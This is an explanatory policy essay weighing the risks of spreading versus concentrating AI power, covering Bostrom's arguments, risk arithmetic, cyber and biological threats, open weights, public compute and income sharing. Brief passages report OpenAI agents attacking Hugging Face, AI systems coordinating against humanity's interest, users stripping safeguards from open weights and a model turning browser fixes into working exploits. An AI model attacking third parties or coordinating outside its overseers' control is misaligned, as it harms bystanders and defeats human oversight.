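Sharing power over AI protects people from a single cruel ruler, but it also gives more people the chance to cause great harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out much of the case against wide distribution in his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He distinguished a control problem, how to make advanced AI do what its designers intend, from a political problem, how to get the people it empowers to use it for the common good. If developers publish their code and research, a single developer is less likely to monopolise AI, which may help with the political problem. But more developers will then be close to the most advanced one, and Bostrom thought this would make the control problem harder. Elon Musk had helped to found OpenAI on the opposite view, that the best defence against misuse is to give AI to as many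 people as possible.

Two years later, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asked what would have happened if a battery, some metal and a piece of glass had been enough. No government could have kept the secret for long or confiscated all the glass, and hundreds of people might each have destroyed a city.

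His hypothesis is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely, unless states become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with one another. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

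Much of the danger comes from what Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Punishment does not deter them. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million fits this description, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide.

Asya Bergal, writing for the research group AI Impacts, raises a similar worry about AGI. Small teams can often catch up cheaply, and the large laboratories are not good at keeping secrets from determined thieves, so a very large number of people might be able to build a dangerous AGI before anyone can build a safe one. Even if a safe AGI came first, it might not protect people from the unsafe ones that followed.

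### The arithmetic of many holders

Suppose n people or organisations each hold an AI that could cause a catastrophe, and each independently causes one with probability p. The chance that they all refrain is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of 1,000 holders has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing harm (p = 0.001), the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. Defences that stop 99 per cent of attempts reduce p to 0.00001 and the overall chance to about 1 per cent.

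| Holders | No defences | Defences stop 99% | Defences stop 99.999% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.00001% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1% |

Defences therefore have to improve about as fast as access spreads. They also have to keep working, because even a 1 per cent yearly risk adds up over time, as in Friederich's argument about lasting abuse.

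Real holders do not act independently. If 1,000 of them run copies of one model, for instance, they share its flaws. Suppose the model has a 0.1 per cent chance of containing a flaw that makes every copy go wrong. Each holder's risk is still 0.1 per cent, but so is the chance of at least one catastrophe, compared with 63 per cent if the risks were independent. But all 1,000 systems would go wrong together, which might be much harder to survive.

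One attack can also encourage others. Bostrom expects that after the first attack with an easily made nuclear bomb, many more people would think of doing the same. But a first attack that did limited damage might frighten governments into protecting everyone better.

The figure of 99 per cent can also mislead. Someone who makes 100 separate attempts against defences that stop 99 per cent of attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once, and an AI agent can make far more than 100. The danger also depends on who holds the AI. A thousand hospitals and universities vetted by a regulator will probably include fewer would-be attackers than a thousand anonymous people who have downloaded a model.

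The formula gives a monopoly (n = 1) the lowest risk if p stays at 0.001 for every n, but it probably would not. A sole holder has nobody to fear, and the people who try hardest to become the sole holder may be the least trustworthy. If p were 0.1 for a monopolist, the monopoly would be about ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe as 1,000 holders with the 99 per cent defences in place.

### How attack and defence compare

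How well defences can work depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack with a technology compared with defending against it. This balance probably differs a good deal between cyberattacks and engineered diseases.

Software is comparatively easy to repair. A developer who finds a flaw can send a fix to millions of machines within hours, and AI helps developers find flaws. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (3 November 2026), Alexander Martin quotes Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in the previous month.

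Attackers use AI too, and on 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to ready-made hacking software, which they combine with cheap, capable open models or with model access from illegal resellers. This software was meant for red teaming, in which an organisation has its own systems attacked to find weaknesses. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

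This is good evidence that open models help attackers, but not that closing the models would have prevented the attacks, because attackers can also get capable AI through the resellers. The NCSC also found that attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and that their tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. Good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agents' attacks are easy to detect because they are noisy, though the NCSC warns that later tools may be stealthier.

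The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* says that defenders can't use AI the way attackers can. One likely reason is that an attacker loses little when an agent breaks something, whereas a hospital can't let an agent experiment on the systems that keep patients alive. David Chismon, who co-wrote the report, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough.

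The abilities of the best models are still growing. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* describes how two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute has built, even though the institute had not planted a flaw for them to find. The NCSC responded on 1 December by advising organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install fixes within hours. Many small organisations, such as village clinics, will struggle to do this, so attackers may keep the advantage over them even if large software companies can defend themselves.

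An engineered disease would be much harder to defend against, because the human immune system can't be updated remotely the way software can. If 100 people had a new virus and infections doubled every three days, about 100 million people would have caught it within 60 days unless something slowed it down. The first Covid-19 vaccines took most of a year to develop and test, and factories then had to make billions of doses.

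Bostrom compares two projects that would each take five semi-skilled people a year. If such a team could build one bulky, low-yield nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if it could make a germ that killed billions from a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years. Some groups have had the motive. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to get biological and nuclear weapons.

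Biology gives defenders one advantage because the attacker has to make something physical. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that people would not own DNA-making machines themselves. This would make it harder to turn a dangerous design into a germ, and it wouldn't restrict anyone's AI, but it would work only if attackers couldn't find another way to make the germ.

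The economist Robin Hanson, in a reply to Bostrom that is also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive. He has seen no data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, germs, hacking or anything else people commonly mention. He also worries that unlikely, extreme scenarios are a poor basis for policy. The NCSC's findings only partly address his doubt, because they show that attacks are becoming cheaper and more frequent, not that each attacker does more damage. The argument about disease rests mainly on what may become possible, so a legislator could reasonably give it less weight. But waiting for a clear trend would be a poor plan if the first evidence of it could be a pandemic.

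Defences also take time to put in place. If a model released in March makes an attack possible and hospitals can't protect themselves until December, they are exposed for nine months, even if the eventual defence is perfect. A restriction that turns out to be unnecessary is easier to reverse than a release, because a government can't get back a model that people have already copied.

### Threats and war between AI systems

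Spreading AI could also cause suffering on a vast scale through conflict, even if every system obeyed its owner and no owner wanted to destroy the world.

Suppose two groups with equally capable AI want the same resources. Either may gain by threatening something the other cares about. If a group gains 10 units when a threat succeeds and loses 1 when it carries out a threat after a refusal, threatening is worthwhile whenever the other side has more than a 1 in 11 chance of giving in. A group can discourage threats by committing never to give in. But the other group may have committed to punishing every refusal, to make its threats credible. If both have made these commitments, the threat is carried out even though both would have preferred a deal.

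The harm could amount to an s-risk (a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale) because an opponent could threaten the people or digital minds that a group cares about. An opponent with a large data centre could create millions of digital minds and threaten to make them suffer. Even an opponent that wasn't sadistic could do this if it thought the threat might work. AI systems could also retaliate within seconds, before anyone could find out whether an apparent attack was an accident.

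More rivals mean more pairs that can come into conflict. A group of n rivals contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is one pair for two rivals, 45 for ten and 4,950 for a hundred. Alliances would reduce the number of separate disputes, though they could also draw more parties into a war.

Even two rivals may be enough for a disaster. During the Cold War, nuclear-armed submarines made it almost impossible to destroy the enemy's whole arsenal in one attack, so neither superpower could safely strike first. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes those submarines easy to find. Each side would then have a reason to attack first, even if only two powers had nuclear weapons rather than a thousand.

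Competition might cause great suffering even if nobody makes threats. Bostrom expects the owners of digital workers to keep copying them until another copy would earn only what it costs to run. If a worker costs $1 an hour to run and earns $5, its owner and the owner's competitors make more copies until the pay falls to $1. That leaves no money for rest or anything else that would make the workers' lives better, assuming they can feel. A country could pass laws to protect them, but owners could move the software abroad almost immediately.

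Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world with one coordinated decision-making body at the highest level. Such a body could outlaw these threats, wars and working conditions. Many people could share control of it, so it need not be a dictatorship. Someone who fears conflict may therefore want only a few independent AI powers, but still want many people to have a say in decisions about AI.

AI could also make conflict rarer. War destroys resources, so both sides would usually prefer some division of them to fighting. People often fail to agree on one because they misjudge each other's strength or don't trust each other's promises. AI systems might be able to inspect one another's code and make promises they can't break. Bostrom accepts that they may have better ways to coordinate than people do, but he sees this as partly a danger, because they might not coordinate in humanity's interest.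 Nobody has seen a war between advanced AI systems, so any estimate of this risk is much more speculative than an estimate of the risk of misuse.

### Why more competitors may take less care

A developer with a long lead has time to stop and check its work. Bostrom gives the example of a safety method that developers can install only after the rest of the AI is finished, and that takes six months to build and test. A leader two years ahead of its nearest rival can do this and still be ahead, but if a dozen rivals are two months behind, the leader may lose its position to someone less careful, along with its influence over what happens next.

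The more developers there are, the more likely it is that one will refuse to wait. If each has a 10 per cent chance of going ahead without the safety method, the chance that at least one does is 65 per cent with ten developers and 88 per cent with twenty. A larger group will also find it harder to agree to wait.

The same problem arises if safety makes an AI less useful. Bostrom imagines a safe system that runs a hundred times more slowly than an unsafe one. A developer far ahead of everyone else could accept this for a while and look for a better method, but in a close race the slower system might lose.

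Openness also helps safety research less than it helps other research. Safety researchers already share much of their work, so publishing everything would mostly speed up the rest of the field. Bostrom does favour openness about safety methods and about a project's goals. He would also like outsiders to contribute to safety work and supervise a project's plans, neither of which requires publishing the model.

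Openness might not even keep power out of a few hands. If everyone had the same algorithms, who was ahead would depend largely on computing power, and governments and rich companies have the most of it. But if computers were already powerful enough and AGI needed only one more idea, a small, unknown group could add that idea to the published work of thousands of others and build AGI first. Under complete secrecy, that group would have to discover everything else for itself.

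Theft can also create a close race without anyone choosing openness, as Christiano warned in the interview with Patel.

A developer's caution also depends on how much the losers get. Suppose a precaution lowers a developer's chance of winning from 50 to 30 per cent, but also lowers the chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing from 20 to 10 per cent. If the winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing, skipping the precaution is worth 0.8 × 50 = 40 to the developer, and taking it is worth only 0.9 × 30 = 27. If the winner gets 60 and the loser gets 40, skipping the precaution is still worth 40, but taking it is worth 0.9 × (0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 40), or about 41.

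In this example, sharing the gains makes it worthwhile for a selfish developer to be careful, but sharing the code would discourage care if it reduced the leader's advantage. A funder worried about racing could therefore support sharing profits but oppose publishing frontier models, provided the developers believe the winner will keep its promise to share.

### The case for spreading AI anyway

Naam expects competition to prevent any one company from winning. In *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (July 2026), he accepts that a world of many AIs will have accidents, malicious use and unintended side effects, as happened with the printing press and the internet. But he thinks people who want a single, well-designed AI need extremely strong evidence that AI is different, because plural societies have lasted better and done more for their people's freedom and well-being.

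Naam's most practical argument is that defenders need access too. In his November interview, he called democratisation the best tool for helping people to secure their own sites. Someone who maintains a small but widely used piece of free software, or runs the computers at a water company, is unlikely to be among the trusted partners who get early access to the best models. If attackers can steal access or buy it from an illegal reseller, restrictions may mainly deny defensive tools to people who obey them.

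This argument works well for cyber security. The NCSC had already forecast that capable open-source models would make it easier to build tools for both attack and defence. A developer could keep much of the benefit by giving the model to the people who maintain important software a few months before releasing it to everyone else. The argument is much weaker for disease, because a program that designs viruses doesn't give a household a laboratory, a vaccine factory or clean air. Most people would be safer if public health agencies had the program but the general public did not.

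Naam also wants developers to check one another's AIs using their own. Suppose three systems inspect a new model for hidden flaws, and each misses a tenth of them. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one flaw in a thousand. But if they share a blind spot that covers 5 per cent of flaws, all three will miss at least that many, and adding more checkers with the same blind spot won't catch those flaws.

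Bostrom gives several reasons to expect such blind spots and other failures. Open development makes it easier for laboratories to build on the same code, so their AIs may all have the same flaw. Simple trading programs have already interacted in unintended ways, as in the 2010 "flash crash" in American share prices. And AIs that keep one another in check might still fail to protect people, just as competition among humans did little to help other human-like species survive. Naam's proposal is still worth adopting, since checks by a rival's AI are better than none, but it would work best with AIs built in different ways by different teams.

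A tyrant can also use controls that are strong enough to prevent misuse. This objection matters especially to Naam, who was born in Egypt under a dictatorship. His father discovered how much the government had lied only after moving to America and reading uncensored books. Naam argues that the proposed safeguards themselves increase the risk of totalitarianism. In *All Watched Over* (2026), Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety, points out that governments have often used real threats to justify restricting freedoms. Soviet spies did operate in America during the McCarthy era, but people later decided that the loss of liberty had not been worth it. Barak supports safeguards, but thinks that trying for perfect safety would fail and also take away people's freedom.

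Bostrom describes an extreme form of prevention, in which everyone must wear a tag with cameras and microphones while AI watches for signs that someone is preparing a terrible attack. Monitoring the whole world would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world output. He argues that nothing weaker would be enough for some "black balls", his term for technologies that by default destroy the civilisation that invents them. But he doesn't recommend building the system, and he acknowledges that it could help despots protect themselves from rebellion.

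Even a very accurate system would accuse huge numbers of innocent people. Suppose 8,000 of the world's eight billion people are planning mass murder, and the system correctly judges 99 per cent of both the guilty and the innocent. It would flag 7,920 of the plotters, but also about 80 million innocent people, roughly 10,000 for every plotter it found. A government that wanted to arrest its critics could easily hide them among the 80 million.

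Some controls do not require the state to watch everybody. Checking DNA orders for dangerous sequences involves a few companies, and licensing the most dangerous models can be done without cameras in anyone's home. The objection is strongest against restrictions that work only with mass surveillance, so supporters of restriction have a reason to act while a few inspections are still enough.

Naam said that he would reconsider if he believed an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. This is a high bar, because a model that helped a terrorist kill a hundred million people would not meet it. But his willingness to reconsider shows that much of his disagreement with Bostrom is about facts, so new evidence about what models can do could change either side's conclusion.

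### A balance of power

In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Dean Ball (2026) tries to take both dangers seriously. Ball belongs to a small OpenAI team that studies how free societies could adapt to advanced AI, though he wrote the post in his own name. He considers concentrated power the largest and most serious category of long-run risk, but he doesn't think the answer is to spread power as widely as possible.

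Ball takes his model from the founders of the United States, who borrowed metaphors from Newton's physics. In a solar system, moons orbit planets and planets orbit a sun, and the bodies differ greatly in size. The founders set ambitious people and institutions against one another so that none could dominate the rest, without trying to make everyone equally powerful.

For AI, Ball wants a world in which no single actor or small group can dominate, and no individual can trivially cause great harm to thousands or millions of people. He thinks individuals should still have broad access to AI and control over how they use it, even if this sometimes means less security or economic growth. He believes a small number of serious risks call for collective action, but would keep it as narrow and modest as possible. He cites the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face as evidence that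 some risks don't come from malicious people, and that decentralisation alone won't solve them.

Ball also wants an AI's actions to be traceable to a responsible person or organisation when they endanger a bystander's body or property, but he thinks people should be free to use AI anonymously in many settings. These aims can conflict, since an agent that someone started anonymously for research may end up breaking into a bank. Ball admits that his principles are in tension and has yet to explain in detail how to balance them.

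The position also assumes that a single limit on AI capability can protect people from both an oppressive government and mass killing by individuals. Citizens may need AI of a certain strength to stand up to a government with an automated army, and at some other strength an AI would let one person kill thousands. A single limit can prevent both dangers only if the first level is lower than the second, so that a legislature can set the limit between them.

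A legislature might avoid this by restricting particular abilities without limiting how capable AI is in general. People could then use a powerful model to protect their computers, check what officials tell them and organise against a coup, but the model would refuse to help design a virus. This works only as long as users can't remove the restriction.

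## Choosing what to share: use, model weights, computing power or income

What people receive determines whether they can remove a model's restrictions, and whether the provider can later take the model back.

### Access to a company's model

Selling or giving away access to AI is the cheapest way to spread its use. Customers don't need chips or expertise, and the company can fix a fault for everyone at once or close the account of someone who is planning an attack.

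But customers receive only the model's answers. The company can raise the price, withdraw the model or change how it behaves, and customers may not notice a change in behaviour. In July 2026 Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, gave an example in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. Anthropic had adopted a policy that could silently worsen its model's answers to users who seemed to be training a competing AI. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski mainly objects that Anthropic assumed the decision was its to make.

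Customers can go to a competitor if a company's AI refuses their requests, but they have no reason to leave if its answers get slightly worse and they don't notice. An opposition party could fight a whole election with an AI adviser that someone had secretly made worse. A legislature could require companies to announce changes to their models, serve all lawful customers on equal terms and give notice before ending a service. These rules would make access more dependable but wouldn't affect the stronger models that companies don't sell.

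Access also fails when computing power runs short. The developer Moonshot AI stopped taking new consumer subscribers on 19 July 2026 because it didn't have enough computing power, according to the Chinese business news site Yicai.

### Early access for trusted defenders and public bodies

A developer can also give selected organisations access to a model before anyone else. Anthropic did this in spring 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which the company describes as the first AI model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that trusted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

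Public bodies could get the same treatment. An electoral commission with a very good model could look for AI-written propaganda, and a parliament's research office could check what ministers say about their own systems. This would reduce the exclusive access that worries Davidson and colleagues in their report on coups. The arrangement costs the developer little, and the developer can end it at any time, which is useful if an organisation turns out to be careless but a problem if the organisation is investigating the developer. Somebody also has to choose the organisations, and small ones are easy to overlook.

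The advantage doesn't last long. Within about five months, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation likewise judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. In June, Uren (2026) had argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that nobody could restrict such abilities to trusted users any longer.

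That goes a little too far, because finding 10,000 vulnerabilities five months early is worthwhile. But a fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so defenders need their head start to last until users have installed the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

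### Open weights

Once people download a model's weights, the developer can't switch off their copies or stop them from removing the safeguards, which is why open weights carry the risks of misuse already described. The developer can still attach legal conditions, as Moonshot AI does with its own licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and can decline to publish the next version.

Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Users of these releases can modify the finished model, but they can't rebuild it or search its training data for the source of a hidden loyalty. In September the Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open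 the Frontier* (2026) supported calls for the United States to develop more open models. Legislators who agree should ask whether public money would buy open weights or open source.

Open-weight models were between three and ten months behind closed ones in 2026, depending on who measured and how. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each open model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first matched its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

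The lag is longer for some abilities. On 16 October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that GLM-5.3 matched the cyber scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put two earlier open models four to seven months behind, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

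The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months where the questions are public and by eight to ten months where they are private. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the shorter figure probably understates the lag.

All these comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, an open model that is three months behind the product is six months behind the company's internal model.

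### Who can run the largest open models

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, is the same size, and K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes even when compressed. A home graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold 2 per cent of that. The chip maker AMD ran Kimi K3 on eight of its MI355X data-centre chips. Hyperstack, which rents out chips, ran it on 32 Nvidia H100s at $64 an hour, or about $560,000 for a year of continuous use.

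A university or a medium-sized company could afford that, but hardly any household could. Households can pay a hosting firm to run the model for them, which is still better than buying access from the developer because many firms can host the same weights. A customer who dislikes one host can switch to another without changing models.

The hosts need chips, though, and five American companies own 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Publishing weights therefore takes power from model developers and gives some of it to the owners of data centres. Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history*, notes that the open-source software movement set out to free computer users but ended up freeing software developers. Open-weight models could similarly give companies and governments real independence while most people only change suppliers.

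Households can run smaller models at home. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards trailed the best models by a year or less. If that still holds, a household might be up to a year behind the best closed models, and a company with data-centre chips might be three to ten months behind.

### Whether a lag of months still spreads power

A year's delay has mattered less than one might expect, because a year-old model could still do much of what people wanted. A delay could matter more if AI research speeds up.

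Mozilla compares open and closed models using data on the length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It finds that this length has been doubling every 5.5 months for closed models and that open models trail them by about 4.4 months. The best closed models can therefore complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open ones can. The table shows how this ratio would change if the doubling time fell but the lag stayed the same.

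| Lag | Doubling every 5.5 months | Every 3 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 6 months | 2.1 times | 4 times | 64 times |
| 12 months | 4.5 times | 16 times | 4,096 times |

Handling longer tasks isn't the same as having more power, and the largest number in the table shouldn't be taken literally. But a lag can clearly become much more important without getting longer.

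The lag might also shrink. By Mozilla's figures, the length of the tasks open models can complete has been doubling every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. The stronger reason to doubt this projection is that followers have less to learn from the leader as they get close. Mozilla also supports open AI, so it has an interest in the result.

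*My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, suggests that closed companies could pull ahead by training their models directly on feedback from users. A developer that publishes its weights sees little of what people do with them. The article also predicts that the long-term outcome will depend more on economics than on ability, since somebody has to keep paying to train models that others can use for free.

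The post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models…* criticises *AI 2027* for ignoring open models. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, AI research speeds up until it produces superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, replied in the comments that a year is so long during an intelligence explosion that models a year behind would be irrelevant. The critic asked how a model could threaten the whole species in 2028 and yet be harmless in everybody's hands in 2029. Kokotajlo answered, without much confidence, that by then an army of superintelligences would find the terrorists and contain any damage.

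They disagree partly because they have different uses of a model in mind. How much a model helps someone make a dangerous germ depends on what it can do, while how much it protects someone from a powerful company depends on how it compares with the company's own model. In a very fast intelligence explosion, open models could fall far behind the company's, and so bring much of the danger of wide access but little of the protection. Kokotajlo's answer also depends on whoever commands the army of superintelligences using it to protect everyone else, which supporters of democratisation doubt would happen.

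If progress stays near its present speed, open models that are three months behind closed ones are still strong enough to limit what a closed company can charge or demand. The case for publishing weights is therefore strongest if progress is gradual, and a government that wants open models to spread power has a reason to keep it gradual.

### Public computing power

A government can give researchers time on public computers instead of a finished model. The researchers can then run open models, test closed ones or train their own. The government can refuse to renew the grant, but it can't take back what they have learned or published.

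Klosowski (2026) reports in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* that in September the US National Science Foundation announced an operations centre for its National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource. The centre will coordinate access to computing power, data and models. Companies produced more than 90 per cent of the notable models of 2025, according to Stanford figures that Klosowski cites. He wants universities to lend one another spare computing time, and hospitals to learn from one another's records without giving up control of them. Each sharing agreement would state what a contributor gets back, such as computing time, research money or access to the resulting model.

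A public pool of 20,000 H100 chips would cost roughly $350 million a year to rent at Hyperstack's price of $2 an hour for each chip. The pool would have only a little over 1 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Shared equally among 500 teams, it would give each team 40 chips, which is enough to run Kimi K3 but far too few to train a rival to it. A single team with all 20,000 would have a bigger computing budget than MiniMax or Z.ai spent on research computing in about a year, and might get fairly close to the frontier.

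The government has to choose between supporting many small projects and one large one. Choosing the large one would give it a good deal of influence over which AI gets built. An independent committee and multi-year grants would make it harder for a minister to reward friendly researchers.

Mozilla describes a modest example from Switzerland, where a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code. No foreign company can withdraw that model from Swiss schools or courts. But a country that wanted its model to stay near the frontier would have to pay repeatedly for new ones.

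### A research commons

Konwinski wants something more ambitious, a research commons where leading scientists from many institutions could do frontier AI research without joining a private company. It would need a great deal of computing power, access to the best models and excellent staff. Governments, philanthropists and companies would all have to contribute.

He compares this with the early internet. Vint Cerf helped develop the protocols that let separate networks communicate, and Tim Berners-Lee designed the web so that anyone could build on it. Telecommunications companies would have preferred a closed system. People later built whole industries on the open internet without asking permission.

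One weakness of the comparison is that AI experiments need chips, so whoever has more chips can do more with the same published idea. A protocol costs almost nothing to copy, so a student could build a website on the same terms as a large company. If the commons published everything, the companies could apply its discoveries at once and on a much larger scale. The commons would also depend on its donors, since a company that lent it a model could withdraw the model or secretly make its answers worse.

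Konwinski accepts that the commons could not match the largest private budgets. He hopes that having less money would push its researchers towards new designs, alignment techniques and tests that the companies overlook. This may happen, but a funder shouldn't count on it. A more dependable benefit is that legislators could consult experts who understand frontier AI and don't work for the companies that sell it. That would be worth paying for even if the commons never built a leading model.

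### Shares of income

Money is the safest thing to share, because it does not directly give anyone the means to design a virus. Recipients can spend it on whatever they need, including AI. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed higher taxes on capital gains, lower taxes on wages and a public wealth fund that would give citizens a stake in growth from AI, as Nusca (2026) reported in *OpenAI imagines a society with, you guessed it, super AI*.

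The payments could be small at first. If AI companies earned $2 trillion a year in profit and an American fund owned a tenth of them, each of 340 million Americans would receive about $590 a year. Sharing the same money among everyone in the world would give each person $25. The payments could become very large if AI came to do most of the world's work, but people would also need them much more by then.

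Paying people an AI dividend without giving them a say leaves them dependent on whoever pays it. Workers can strike, but people who live on a dividend give the payer nothing in return, so the payer loses nothing by withholding the money. The payer could cut the dividend, or stop paying people who join protests. Even a generous payer would decide how much is enough, and the recipients would have no way to contest that decision.

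Alaska shows how voting gives people some control over a dividend. The state pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor cut it roughly in half, and two years later Alaskans elected a candidate who had promised to restore it. They had little economic power over the fund, but they could replace the governor. People would not have that option if their dividend came from a foreign company or from a government that no longer held fair elections.

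The design of a scheme can reduce this dependence. A company can stop making donations, and a legislature can repeal a tax. A fund that already owns shares is harder to undo, because someone has to take the shares away. If the shares carry votes that citizens or their representatives can cast, the fund also gives the public some influence over the company. But a fund controlled by the government would give that influence to officials, and would do nothing to prevent a head of government from seizing power.

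### Collective bargaining over data

The people who write, photograph and record the material AI companies train on could also demand payment and some control in return. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) make this case in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*.

Vincent and colleagues start from an old problem in economics. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero even when it was expensive to produce. AI makes the problem worse because it can cheaply extract the useful content of a public document. The gains then go mainly to whoever has the most capital to exploit the information. They therefore doubt that open models alone would spread power, because even if everyone had the same model and the same facts, the richest could do the most with them.

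Producers acting alone have little bargaining power. For example, if 100 newspapers covered roughly the same events, a developer that lost one might lose $5 million in value, because the other 99 would fill most of the gap. Losing all 100 might cost it $3 billion. The newspapers could ask for at most $5 million each, or $500 million in total, if they negotiated separately, but up to $3 billion if they negotiated together.

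Under the proposal, journalists, scientists, artists and ordinary users would hand their data to trusted intermediaries, which would negotiate for them. The intermediaries could bargain for conditions as well as money, such as a ban on certain uses or a duty to report how the company used the data. This would give data suppliers a small say that a dividend doesn't provide. Intermediaries could also keep some data private and use it to test AI systems that had not been trained on it.

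The most immediate obstacle is competition law, which may treat a group of sellers who agree on terms as an illegal cartel. Vincent and colleagues want regulators to state that these groups are lawful, or to exempt them. Researchers would also need better ways to estimate how much a given set of data improves a model, for either side to judge what price is fair. And producers would have to stop developers from taking the data in some other way.

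The less a developer needs people's data, the weaker the threat to withhold it. Developers already have copies of much of what people have published, and they increasingly train models on text written by other models and on tasks that a computer can check. If this continues, data suppliers could lose their bargaining power much as workers may lose theirs. Medical records, new scientific measurements and current news should keep their value for longer. Bargaining over data is therefore worth trying while developers still need it, but it seems unlikely to restrain a company that has AGI.

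### A gradual plan to give everyone each new model

One gradual plan is meant to stop any developer from getting far enough ahead to dominate everyone else. Everybody first gets a personal AI assistant that is clever but well short of superintelligence. Developers then make a model that is slightly better, but not by enough to defeat all the earlier assistants combined. Everyone receives the new model, and the process repeats.

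The plan addresses the possibility that a developer will promise to share superintelligence and then decide not to. If the developer kept one small improvement for itself, it would risk a conflict with the rest of the world that it couldn't win.

A simple formula makes the condition more exact. Let s be the developer's share of the world's computing power, and let its new model be g times as effective as everyone else's with the same computing power. The developer's strength is then s × g and everyone else's is 1 − s. The developer stays weaker while

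g < (1 − s)/s.

The last column below assumes that each generation is 1.3 times as effective as the one before.

| Developer's share of computing power | g must stay below | Generations it could withhold and still be weaker |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 8 |
| 20% | 4 | 5 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |

A developer with a fifth of the world's computing power would need a model four times as effective as everyone else's to match them combined. With two-fifths, a model one and a half times as effective would be enough. In Epoch AI's illustration of future growth, the combined share of OpenAI and Anthropic rises from a fifth to about two-fifths in two and a half years. If they acted as one, the largest safe improvement would shrink from fourfold to about one and a half times. A law limiting any developer's share of computing power would therefore help the plan work, even if it didn't slow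 research.

The formula is too optimistic because it assumes that everyone else acts together and uses all their chips to resist. If only half of the remaining computing power joined in, the limit for a developer with a fifth of the total would fall from 4 to 2. For a developer with two-fifths, it would fall to 0.75, making that developer stronger even without a better model. Most people would also need time to notice the danger and agree on what to do, while the developer could prepare in secret.

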